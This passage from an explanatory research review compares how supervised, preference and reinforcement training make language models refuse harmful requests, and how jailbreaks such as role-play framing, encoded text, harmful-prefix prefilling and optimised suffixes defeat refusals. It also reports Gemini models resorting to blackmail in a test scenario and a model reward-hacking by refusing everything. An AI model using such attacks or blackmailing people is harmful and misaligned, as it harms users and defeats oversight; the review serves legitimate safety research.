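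The StrongREJECT test had 60 prompts in each of seven classes: plain requests, four ways of reframing a request and two ways of encoding its text. After plain supervised fine-tuning, Llama gave harmful answers to 65% of role-play prompts and 57% of prompts using one other framing, compared with roughly 20% to 30% for the other attacks. Training with reasoning cut the rates for these two framings to between 10% and 17%, and after ORPO Llama gave almost no harmful answers. Gemma followed the same pattern, and its rate on the most effective framing attacks fell from 50–60% to zero after ORPO.

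Qwen3 had the opposite weakness. All its versions resisted changed framing fairly well, but the base model gave harmful answers to over 70% of the encoded requests. The ORPO version still failed on 11 of the 60 prompts (18%) with one of the encodings, which accounted for most of its 16 failures on the whole test. Nguyen and colleagues call the class results preliminary. With 60 prompts, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of 5%.

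### Where the models compute refusal

The researchers also looked for differences inside the models, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation (the layer's internal numbers) on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones. The difference is a refusal direction, along which the model's internal state moves when a prompt is harmful.

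In all three models, the refusal directions after plain supervised fine-tuning and after ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after reasoning training. ORPO therefore changed the refusal direction less than reasoning training did, even though it lowered attack success more.

To find the parts that matter for refusal, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activation of one part with its activation on the paired harmless prompt, and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing:

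effect = (gap after the swap − gap on the harmful prompt) / (gap on the harmless prompt − gap on the harmful prompt)

The gap is the model's score for the most likely refusing token minus its score for the most likely complying token. If the gap is 4 on the harmful prompt, −2 on the harmless one and 1 after the swap, the effect is (1 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = 0.5, so this part accounts for half of the difference. A negative effect means the part was making refusal less likely.

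Late layers had the largest effects in every model, but the parts within them differed:

- In Llama, the strongest part after plain supervised fine-tuning was a single attention head, with an effect of −0.33. After reasoning training, it was one MLP (a block that processes each token's information separately), with an effect of 0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs.
- In Gemma, plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal evenly, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47 for all the parts tested. Reasoning training made the effects uneven, with the largest in MLPs.
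- In Qwen3, MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that supervised Llama and Gemma are vulnerable to attacks that change a request's framing because their refusals depend on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. They also suggest that Qwen3's reliance on MLPs protects it from these attacks but not from attacks that encode the request.

The evidence for this link is a correlation across nine trained models, and Gemma fits it badly. Its refusals were spread evenly after both plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, yet the plain fine-tuned version failed on more than half of the prompts in some framing classes and the ORPO version on none. The patching also used plain requests, so it doesn't show what happens inside a model during a successful attack.

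A causal test would change where a model computes refusal and then check whether its weaknesses change too. The researchers came closest by adjusting single attention heads while the model was running, but this made Llama repeat one token over and over and had little effect on supervised Gemma. Adding the refusal direction to whole layers worked better, lowering the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 36% to 17% for the Gemma model trained with reasoning. This confirms that the direction influences refusal, but doesn't show that spreading refusal over more parts of a model makes it harder to attack.

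### What the rejected answers contribute

The simplest way to isolate the effect of the rejected answers is to train one model on only the chosen answers and another on the full pairs. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) includes this comparison for general quality rather than safety. DPO improved on the starting model much more than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers did. In a smaller experiment, a method that imitated only the best answers learned faster when it was also trained to make poor answers less likely. Sampling new answers from the model during training generally helped too, especially when the best answers were very different from what the model already wrote. So rejected answers and the model's own outputs can bring separate benefits.

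Learning from chosen answers and learning from rejected ones can also interact in ways that are hard to predict. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits each DPO update into a part from the chosen answers and a part from the rejected ones. Even when the model had written all the answers itself during training, the full update scored low compared with its two parts, which suggests that the parts largely cancelled out. The paper concludes that the source of the answers doesn't by itself determine how the two parts combine.

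For safety, a rejected answer is only useful if it differs from the chosen one in the right way. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, kept the DPO loss and the 10,000 prompts the same and changed only who wrote the pairs. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all of which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on general and safety data. GPT-4o then scored the answers to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and an answer counted as a failure only if it got the worst score. The sources of the pairs ranked as follows, from safest to least safe:

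1. The model wrote every answer, and a reward model picked the best and worst.
2. Several models wrote answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst.
3. A stronger model or a human-labelled dataset supplied the chosen answer, and the model in training wrote the rejected one.

When the researchers used the same methods to build preference pairs from general prompts, the source of the answers barely changed average scores on five general benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande.

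Wang and colleagues explain the safety ranking by how easily the chosen answers can be told apart from the rejected ones. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the two groups. A model can reduce its loss on such pairs by picking up GPT-4o's style, without learning which content is harmful. When one model wrote both answers, style does little to distinguish them.

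Part of the gap may arise simply because the model's own answer in the third group was sometimes marked as rejected by default, even when it was a good refusal, so training pushed the model away from it. But a reward model also checked the pairs in the second group, and those still gave worse results than the model's own answers. AdvBench's requests are undisguised, so the ranking may not hold for jailbreaks.

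### Supervised training on the model's own answers

A model can also learn from its own answers without any rejected ones. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) did this with the ordinary supervised loss on reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. The method is context distillation with a safety filter. For harmful prompts, an instruction told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, and Llama-Guard removed any unsafe answers.

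The instruction was essential. In a version without it, the researchers sampled five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. If a model answers a prompt safely half the time, the prompt has about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of being kept, so the data consists mostly of prompts the model already handles well. For Qwen3 8B, the average failure rate was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on this version's data and 4.5% with ThinkSafe. The average covers harmful answers on three test sets and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

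For the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, the researchers also tried two methods that sample new answers throughout training. On-policy self-distillation trains the model to match the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy that is given the refusal instruction. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

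| Training for Qwen3 0.6B | Who writes the answers | Do worse answers count against the model? | Average failure rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.2% | – |
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek R1, before training | No | 41.9% | – |
| ThinkSafe | The model, before training | No | 29.7% | 3.05 |
| On-policy self-distillation | The model, during training | No | 28.9% | 37.2 |
| GRPO | The model, during training | Yes, through low scores | 37.0% | 21.3 |

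In this test, a supervised loss on the model's own answers did better than reinforcement learning, and sampling fresh answers added less than a point. The test used only one very small model, and GRPO might have done better with another reward or more tuning. ThinkSafe also had the lowest failure rate in six of seven comparisons with other supervised methods. The exception was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, where STAR-1 had a failure rate of 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for ThinkSafe. However, STAR-1 refused 12% of harmless XSTest prompts, while ThinkSafe refused 1.6%. Lee and colleagues note that ThinkSafe relies on safety knowledge the model already has, so it may not work on a base model.

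Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found a larger benefit from fresh answers. They compared their method OPSA, also a form of on-policy self-distillation, with their own reproduction of ThinkSafe on the same prompts. On a 100-point safety scale that also counts over-refusal, OPSA scored 4.0 points higher on average across five models. The gain was 8.9 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B but only 0.3 for Qwen3 8B.

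The researchers also tested 30 guiding texts and picked the one that most often turned the frozen copy's unsafe answers into safe ones. They found that better guiding texts led to safer trained models. On Qwen3 0.6B, OPSA gained 5.5 points, whereas Lee and colleagues had gained less than one from self-distillation with a plain refusal instruction. The two studies also differ in their tests and in how many weights they trained, but the choice of guiding text could account for much of OPSA's advantage.

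Attacks succeeded less often on average against OPSA than against ThinkSafe in 13 of 20 combinations of model and attack. OPSA's advantage was most consistent against attacks on the opening words of the answer, where it did better on all five models. Against an attacker that rewrites its request after each failure, it did worse on three of the five.

Human-written jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen3 8B in only 1.4% of attempts after ThinkSafe and 0.7% after OPSA. Yet at least one of the many jailbreaks worked for 91% of the harmful requests after ThinkSafe and for 62% after OPSA.

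### Reinforcement learning for reasoning models

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond SFT* that reinforcement learning is a better way to make reasoning models safe than supervised fine-tuning. They trained each of two models on STAR-1's prompts, once with supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1's answers and once with reinforcement learning, where a reward model scored the model's own answers. They also fine-tuned on two other safety datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

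| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B: AttaQ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3 8B: AttaQ | Qwen3 8B: AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Supervised, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

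Reinforcement learning came first in every column, by 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of supervised dataset mattered far more, with the best and worst 0.22 to 0.39 apart. A developer with poor examples would gain more from replacing them than from changing the loss.

AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, and the study didn't test for over-refusal, so part of the lead could be due to extra caution. Jia and colleagues also didn't use targeted attacks. Reinforcement learning preserved reasoning slightly better in most tests, but Qwen3 scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after supervised training on STAR-1 (59.8%) than after reinforcement learning (58.3%).

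Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, tested their models under attack. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant and briefly fine-tuned it on DeepSeek R1's reasoning about harmful prompts. They then continued with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and about the same amount of computation. A fourth version used reinforcement learning but left out the reasoning from the start. They trained each version with five shares of harmful prompts, from 10% to 90%.

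Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better on average than supervised fine-tuning with reasoning. It was safer against rewritten requests but less safe against automatically optimised text.

DPO trains the model on rejected answers, but like supervised fine-tuning, it barely made the model safer as the share of harmful prompts rose. Reinforcement learning did make the model safer as that share rose, so rejected answers alone were not enough in this experiment. Reinforcement learning also had the model practice on its own newly generated answers and scored each one, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the practice from that of the scoring.

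Reinforcement learning also needed the right mix of prompts. When Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts, the model soon earned nearly the full reward by refusing everything, and its reasoning became shorter. They prevented this by adding harmless and borderline prompts with a separate reward for being helpful.

### Gemini without its later training stages

These experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal post from 2026, reports a test on much more capable ones. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, put them through only the supervised stage of training, and compared them with the production models.

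The supervised-only models and the production models scored about the same on tests that included unsafe answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, choices in ethical dilemmas, cheating on a programming task and behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The team had not expected this result, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour.

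The result concerns one family of models, and the team warns against applying it to others. None of the listed tests is a set of jailbreaks, so preference training could still have made the production models harder to jailbreak. The later stages also include more than preference training, and some parts could have cancelled out others. One reader replied that Google's safety reinforcement learning might be ineffective, in which case we can infer little from the comparison about what a better version could do.

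Another reader asked what the supervised stage included, and whether training on the answers of a model with a system prompt would count. The post doesn't describe where the data came from. In a follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a Google DeepMind team found that the source of the answers can have a large effect. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's supervised data, keeping the prompts fixed and changing which model wrote the answers.

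Two odd habits of Gemini models are doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the training answers, and largely disappeared with Olmo 3's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told that it was wrong, depended much less on which model wrote the answers.

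About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date, and these were the suspected source of the model's confusion about the year. Dropping them had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo 3's removed the confusion. Apparently, the model could still learn the habit from the remaining Gemini answers unless it was also trained on examples of what to do instead.

The follow-up didn't test refusals or attacks, but it shows how supervised fine-tuning can pass a trait from one model to another. Google DeepMind points out that this includes traits the first model acquired through reinforcement learning. If earlier Gemini models wrote some of the supervised data, the supervised-only models may already have acquired much of what those earlier models learned from preference training.

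## Why can refusal learned from examples fail under attack?

Saferpaca and the imitation model refused nearly every plain harmful request, but optimised text raised the rate of harmful answers from both by at least 40 percentage points. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such failures, but tested most of them on preference-trained models. Even a correct explanation would therefore not necessarily show that imitation is weaker than preference training.

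### Competing goals and gaps in coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why attacks succeed. One is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attack can make these goals conflict. The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and styles than safety training, so a model may be able to follow a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

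Both problems appear in supervised safety training. Saferpaca's data had ten ordinary instructions for every refusal, and the loss rewarded compliance with the ordinary instructions just as it rewarded refusal in the other examples. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on harmful questions still complied fairly often with harmful instructions, which is a small case of mismatched generalisation.

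Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main test set had 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from the developers' own red-teaming. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of them. When the attack could be chosen separately for each prompt, every model gave harmful answers to almost all of them. Changing only the part of an attack that was meant to create a conflict between goals removed most or all of its effect.

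Training against one type of attack gave narrow protection. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and none of the role-play attacks worked on it. However, Claude also refused a harmless request phrased the same way, and other attacks still succeeded. Greater ability also brought new weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests, while GPT-4 could read them and often answered them.

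OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models on preferences, so neither problem is specific to imitation. Wei and colleagues argue that RLHF itself makes the goals compete, because its penalty for moving away from the starting model works against the safety reward. They could not inspect any of the three models' training data, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

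A different explanation concerns where in an answer the refusal happens. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a compliant phrase 1% of the time, and such an opening leads to harm 95% of the time. If all other openings are safe, then

p(harm) = p(compliant opening) × p(harm | compliant opening) = 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

Only 0.95% of answers to plain requests are harmful, so the model looks very safe on them. If an attack raises the probability of a compliant opening to 80%, then 76% of answers are harmful, even though the probability that such an opening leads to a harmful answer is still 95%. If training had cut that second probability to 20%, the same attack would produce harm in only 16% of answers.

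Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use the term shallow alignment for safety training that mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. To measure it, they collected 330 harmful instructions and had an altered version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then ran a chat model and its base model over the same answers and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every position:

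divergence at position k = Σ p(token) × log( p(token) / q(token) )

Here p and q are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assign to the next token, given the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If the chat model gives 0.55 and 0.45 and the base model gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.005.

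For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted nearly the same continuation as the base model, which had no safety training.

Two other findings are consistent with this explanation. Llama 2-Chat 7B began 96.1% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers began the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model can already continue a refusal, so it can score well on safety tests after learning only how to start one.

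The chat models were vulnerable when an attacker controlled how their answers began. When its answer started with the first five tokens of a harmful one, Llama 2-Chat 7B went on to give a harmful answer 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%. Other attacks can have the same effect less directly. Attackers usually optimise text to make a compliant opening more likely, and sampling many answers at unusual settings will eventually produce such an opening by chance.

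Llama 2-Chat and Gemma both had preference training, so these results can't show that supervised refusals are shallower. Qi and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem with either method. People who write demonstrations have no natural reason to start complying with a harmful request and then refuse. RLHF scores only the answers the model writes itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training can't teach it what to do after one.

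*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that this kind of evidence doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model. The survey agrees that some training changes refusals more readily than deeper knowledge in some models and settings.

### Why both losses favour the opening

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces shallow alignment to how the losses work. For a target token with probability p, the supervised loss pushes up that token's raw score with strength 1 − p. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later token 0.98, because the refusal is already under way, the push is only 0.02. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start of the refusal.

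The same applies when DPO lowers the probability of a harmful answer. If the base model assigns a later token a probability near 1, the gradient for that token is very small whether training raises or lowers its probability. Lyu and colleagues proved that if later tokens are nearly certain and the updates are small enough, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the later tokens' probabilities close to the base model's. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) extends a similar argument to RLHF.

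Real models only roughly meet the condition in the proof. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, well short of certainty. Training therefore has a weaker but not negligible effect on later tokens.

### Teaching a model to recover

If the weakness lies in the second step, developers can train on that step directly. Qi and colleagues did this with recovery examples, in which the model sees a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer and learns to switch to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 256 harmful requests, using the ordinary supervised loss. The refusal came first half the time and followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. They also mixed in the model's own answers to ordinary Alpaca instructions to keep it useful.

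| Attack on Llama 2-Chat 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

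The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as the explanation predicts. Optimised text still worked on almost a fifth of requests, so a harmful opening may not be the only reason it works.

The table doesn't show whether more refusals of the usual kind would have helped as much, but Lyu and colleagues make that comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on the same safety data in three ways, each with a supervised loss. They then tested the models with harmful text of different lengths, placed either at the start of the answer or partway through a refusal.

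| Fine-tuning | Harmful start, 25 tokens | Harmful start, 100 tokens | Harmful text later, 25 tokens | Harmful text later, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text at any point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same starting model, loss and refusals, and differ only in whether the refusal follows a harmful start. Putting the refusal after a harmful start cut the success rate from 75% to 4% for the shorter passage. So the supervised loss can teach a model to recover if the training examples include such recoveries.

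The second row also shows that a model trained on the original examples to recover at the start of an answer was less able to recover later, even after it had begun to refuse. For the third row, the researchers tried 32 positions in each refusal, found the one where the current model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained it to recover from there. Attacks using optimised text also succeeded less often against this version than against the original chat model (2.5% versus 34.5%).

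Both experiments started from Llama 2-Chat, so they don't show how well recovery examples would work in a model with no preference training.

Protection also weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested passages of up to 2,500 tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 500 tokens, models trained on recovery examples refused only about 40% of the time. For chat models without such training, refusal rates on AdvBench usually fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after just 25 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, kept refusing for longer, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

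Their remedy intervenes while the model writes, without changing its weights. Chat models have learned to decide, at the markers that open the assistant's turn, whether to refuse, so the system inserts those markers into a side copy of the answer at regular intervals. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the system stops the answer if they contain a refusal. In the other, a simple classifier uses the model's internal activations at the markers to classify the text as harmful or harmless.

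The classifier stopped nearly all harmful answers at every length. It also cut the average success rate of other attacks from over 50% to below 3%, and rarely stopped harmless answers. So the models' activations contained clear information that the text was harmful, even while the models kept writing it. This suggests that the models fail to act on that information, rather than failing to recognise harm. The method only protects systems whose operator controls how answers are generated, because anyone running an open model can leave out the classifier.

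Training a model to reason about safety can also extend the effect of training beyond the opening. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its reasoning-based training kept the divergence high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but low on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before replying. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Training also made the reply itself safer, but overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so the decision remains a possible weak point.

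### How three training methods separate unsafe requests

These studies mostly examined finished chat models, whose developers had combined several kinds of training. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, instead trained very small models, with about 3 million parameters, on an artificial language that they could control completely. Each request combined an operation with some text to apply it to. The combination determined whether a request was unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The correct response to an unsafe request was a special null token, which stood for refusal.

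They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning. Unlearning here minimizes the supervised loss minus a small multiple of the loss on the unwanted answer, so, like DPO, it also makes that answer less likely.

The attacks followed Wei and colleagues' two explanations. Two attacks created competing objectives by mixing safe and unsafe operations or safe and unsafe text. The third tested mismatched generalisation with an operation that the model had learned in pretraining but that was absent from its safety training. The table shows how accurately each model carried out requests it should have refused, so lower accuracy is safer.

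| Training | Plain unsafe requests refused | Mixed operations | Mixed text | Unfamiliar operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 99.6% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

All three models refused almost all plain unsafe requests, but the supervised model was much easier to attack with mixed operations. The two stronger attacks defeated all three models. The gap on mixed operations was smaller with a lower learning rate, at 92.5% for the supervised model and 56.1% for DPO.

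To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers measured how close each request's activations were to the average for safe requests and to the average for unsafe ones:

score = distance from the unsafe average − distance from the safe average

A request at distance 5 from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe average scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the model represents it as safe. After safety training, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, especially in later layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning.

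The separation came from a small change to the weights that strongly affected unsafe requests but had almost no effect on safe ones. The change moved the activations of unsafe requests in directions that the original weights hardly used. Successful attacks produced activations similar to those of safe requests, so the change barely affected them and the model complied. This illustrates mismatched generalisation, in which the model has a working refusal mechanism that the attack fails to trigger.

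Supervised fine-tuning seems to teach the model a weaker version of the same mechanism that the other methods teach. When Jain and colleagues scaled up the change that supervised fine-tuning had made to the weights, the model resisted attacks better and still handled safe requests well.

The researchers found similar clusters in Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3's chat model, but not in the Llama 2 base model. These chat models had been through preference training, so only the experiments with the artificial language compare the methods. A refusal in that language was a single repeated token, which leaves out most of what makes the opening of a real refusal important.

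### What a rejected answer adds

Jain and colleagues' result fits the idea that supervised fine-tuning is weaker because its loss never includes a harmful answer to make less likely. Hong and colleagues had shown that training only on chosen answers can make rejected ones more likely too. Ordinary demonstrations make the compliant opening in the example rarer, but they never show the model what to do after it.

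A rejected answer lets training change the second step but doesn't ensure that it will. DPO uses the probability of the whole rejected answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the two steps. Training can make the harmful answer ten times less likely by cutting the probability of the opening from 0.01 to 0.001, or that of the second step from 0.95 to 0.095. Both changes lower the loss by the same amount. But if an attack raises the probability of the opening to 0.8, the model with the less likely opening still gives harmful answers 76% of the time, while the model with the less likely second step gives them 7.6% of the time.

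DPO's weight on each pair also shrinks as the margin grows. With β at 0.1, the weight is below 0.01 by the time the margin reaches 50. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that this makes it hard to raise the refusal's probability further, even if it is still fairly low.

DPO tends to make both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely, which *Rethinking DPO* (2025) links to the rejected answer dominating the loss. In safety training, some of the other answers that become more likely as a result could also be harmful. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the comparison with two separate terms, a supervised loss on recovery examples and a penalty on harmful answers. The supervised loss keeps its full weight however far apart the two answers are.

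*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes the order of the data. Training starts with pairs for which the untrained model's own answer is already close to the safe one, then adds harder pairs over three stages. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference, which resets the margin to zero and returns DPO's training updates to full strength.

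They tested this on versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose refusals had been removed. To see how deep the training went, they measured how much less likely it made each token of an unsafe answer:

suppression = log p(token) before training − log p(token) after training

Total suppression over roughly the first 128 tokens was about three times as large as with standard DPO. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The average success rate of five attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed close to zero. The success rate of attacks on the opening fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3, but only from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama 3.

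Standard DPO was only partly shallow by this measure. An average suppression of 3.3 makes each later token about 27 times less likely, yet attacks on the opening still succeeded 34% to 60% of the time. Making one harmful text unlikely does not prevent the model from writing a different one. The study did not compare DPO with a supervised model, so it shows how to improve DPO but not whether DPO is better than imitation.

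A rejected answer is also useful only if it is harmful. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check two public preference datasets. It classified 87% of the rejected answers in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF as safe, and 82% of the *chosen* answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. The safe rejected answers in HH-RLHF could explain why DPO on that dataset gave Meade and colleagues' small model no advantage under attack, since the model would mostly have learned to prefer one safe answer to another.

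### Which weaknesses come from imitation?

Competing objectives, mismatched generalisation and shallow alignment affect both supervised and preference training. The clearest evidence for all three comes from models that had been through preference training. Of the explanations here, only the lack of a rejected answer in the training signal is specific to the supervised loss.

That difference probably has some effect. It is the simplest explanation for the gap on mixed operations in Jain and colleagues' small models, and it fits the lower attack success that Nguyen and colleagues found with ORPO. But it didn't protect the small models from stronger attacks. Recovery examples also made Llama 2-Chat far more robust without putting a harmful answer in the loss.

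Much of the weakness of example-trained models therefore seems to come from the examples developers usually choose, which pair a plain request with an answer that is safe from its first word. The supervised loss doesn't require such examples. Tülu 3's supervised checkpoint, which had trained on many adversarial prompts, resisted attacks better than the later preference-trained checkpoints.

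## Does safety training survive later fine-tuning?

Many chat models get more training after release. A company might fine-tune one on medical questions or its own customer-service records, usually with the ordinary supervised loss, which measures only how well the model fits the new data. If that data contains no harmful requests, the model can become less likely to refuse them without any change in the loss.

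The gradient argument that Lu and colleagues used to explain over-refusal also applies here. One small training step on an ordinary example changes the probability of a refusal by roughly

change in log p(refusal | harmful prompt) ≈ η × g(ordinary answer) · g(refusal)

where η is the learning rate and each g is a gradient, as before. If the two gradients partly oppose each other, the refusal becomes less likely. Suppose each step lowers its log-probability by 0.001. After 1,000 such steps, a refusal that started with a probability of 0.99 would have a probability of about 0.36. The method that taught the model to refuse would then have taught it to comply.

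### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this effect in Llama 2-Chat 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned both models separately on two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, for one pass each. They also trained Llama 2-Chat on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for teaching language models to follow instructions about images. For Llama 2-Chat, they used the officially recommended settings.

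They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the average score and the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Average score | Answers scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
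| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 1.05 → 1.95 | 0% → 18.8% |

Safety fell in all five cases, most consistently for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. The original safety training may have covered these topics less well. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further. The study also found that someone can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on data chosen for that purpose.

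Both models had gone through preference training, so this weakness isn't specific to refusals learned from examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training, or that training purely for helpfulness may work against it. Shallow alignment may also be a cause, because a small change to the first few tokens could undo a refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two more proposals from other researchers, that safety depends on a small part of the weights and that fine-tuning quickly pulls a model back towards its much larger pretraining data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound.

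Mixing refusals into the new data can partly restore safety. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples to Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful fell from 31.8% with Alpaca alone to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Qi and colleagues say they expected this because the original model had learned safety through RLHF, while their fix used only supervised examples. They didn't test that explanation, and the gap could also reflect the amount of data, since OpenAI had presumably used far more than 1,000 safety examples.

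### A safety prompt works better if training leaves it out

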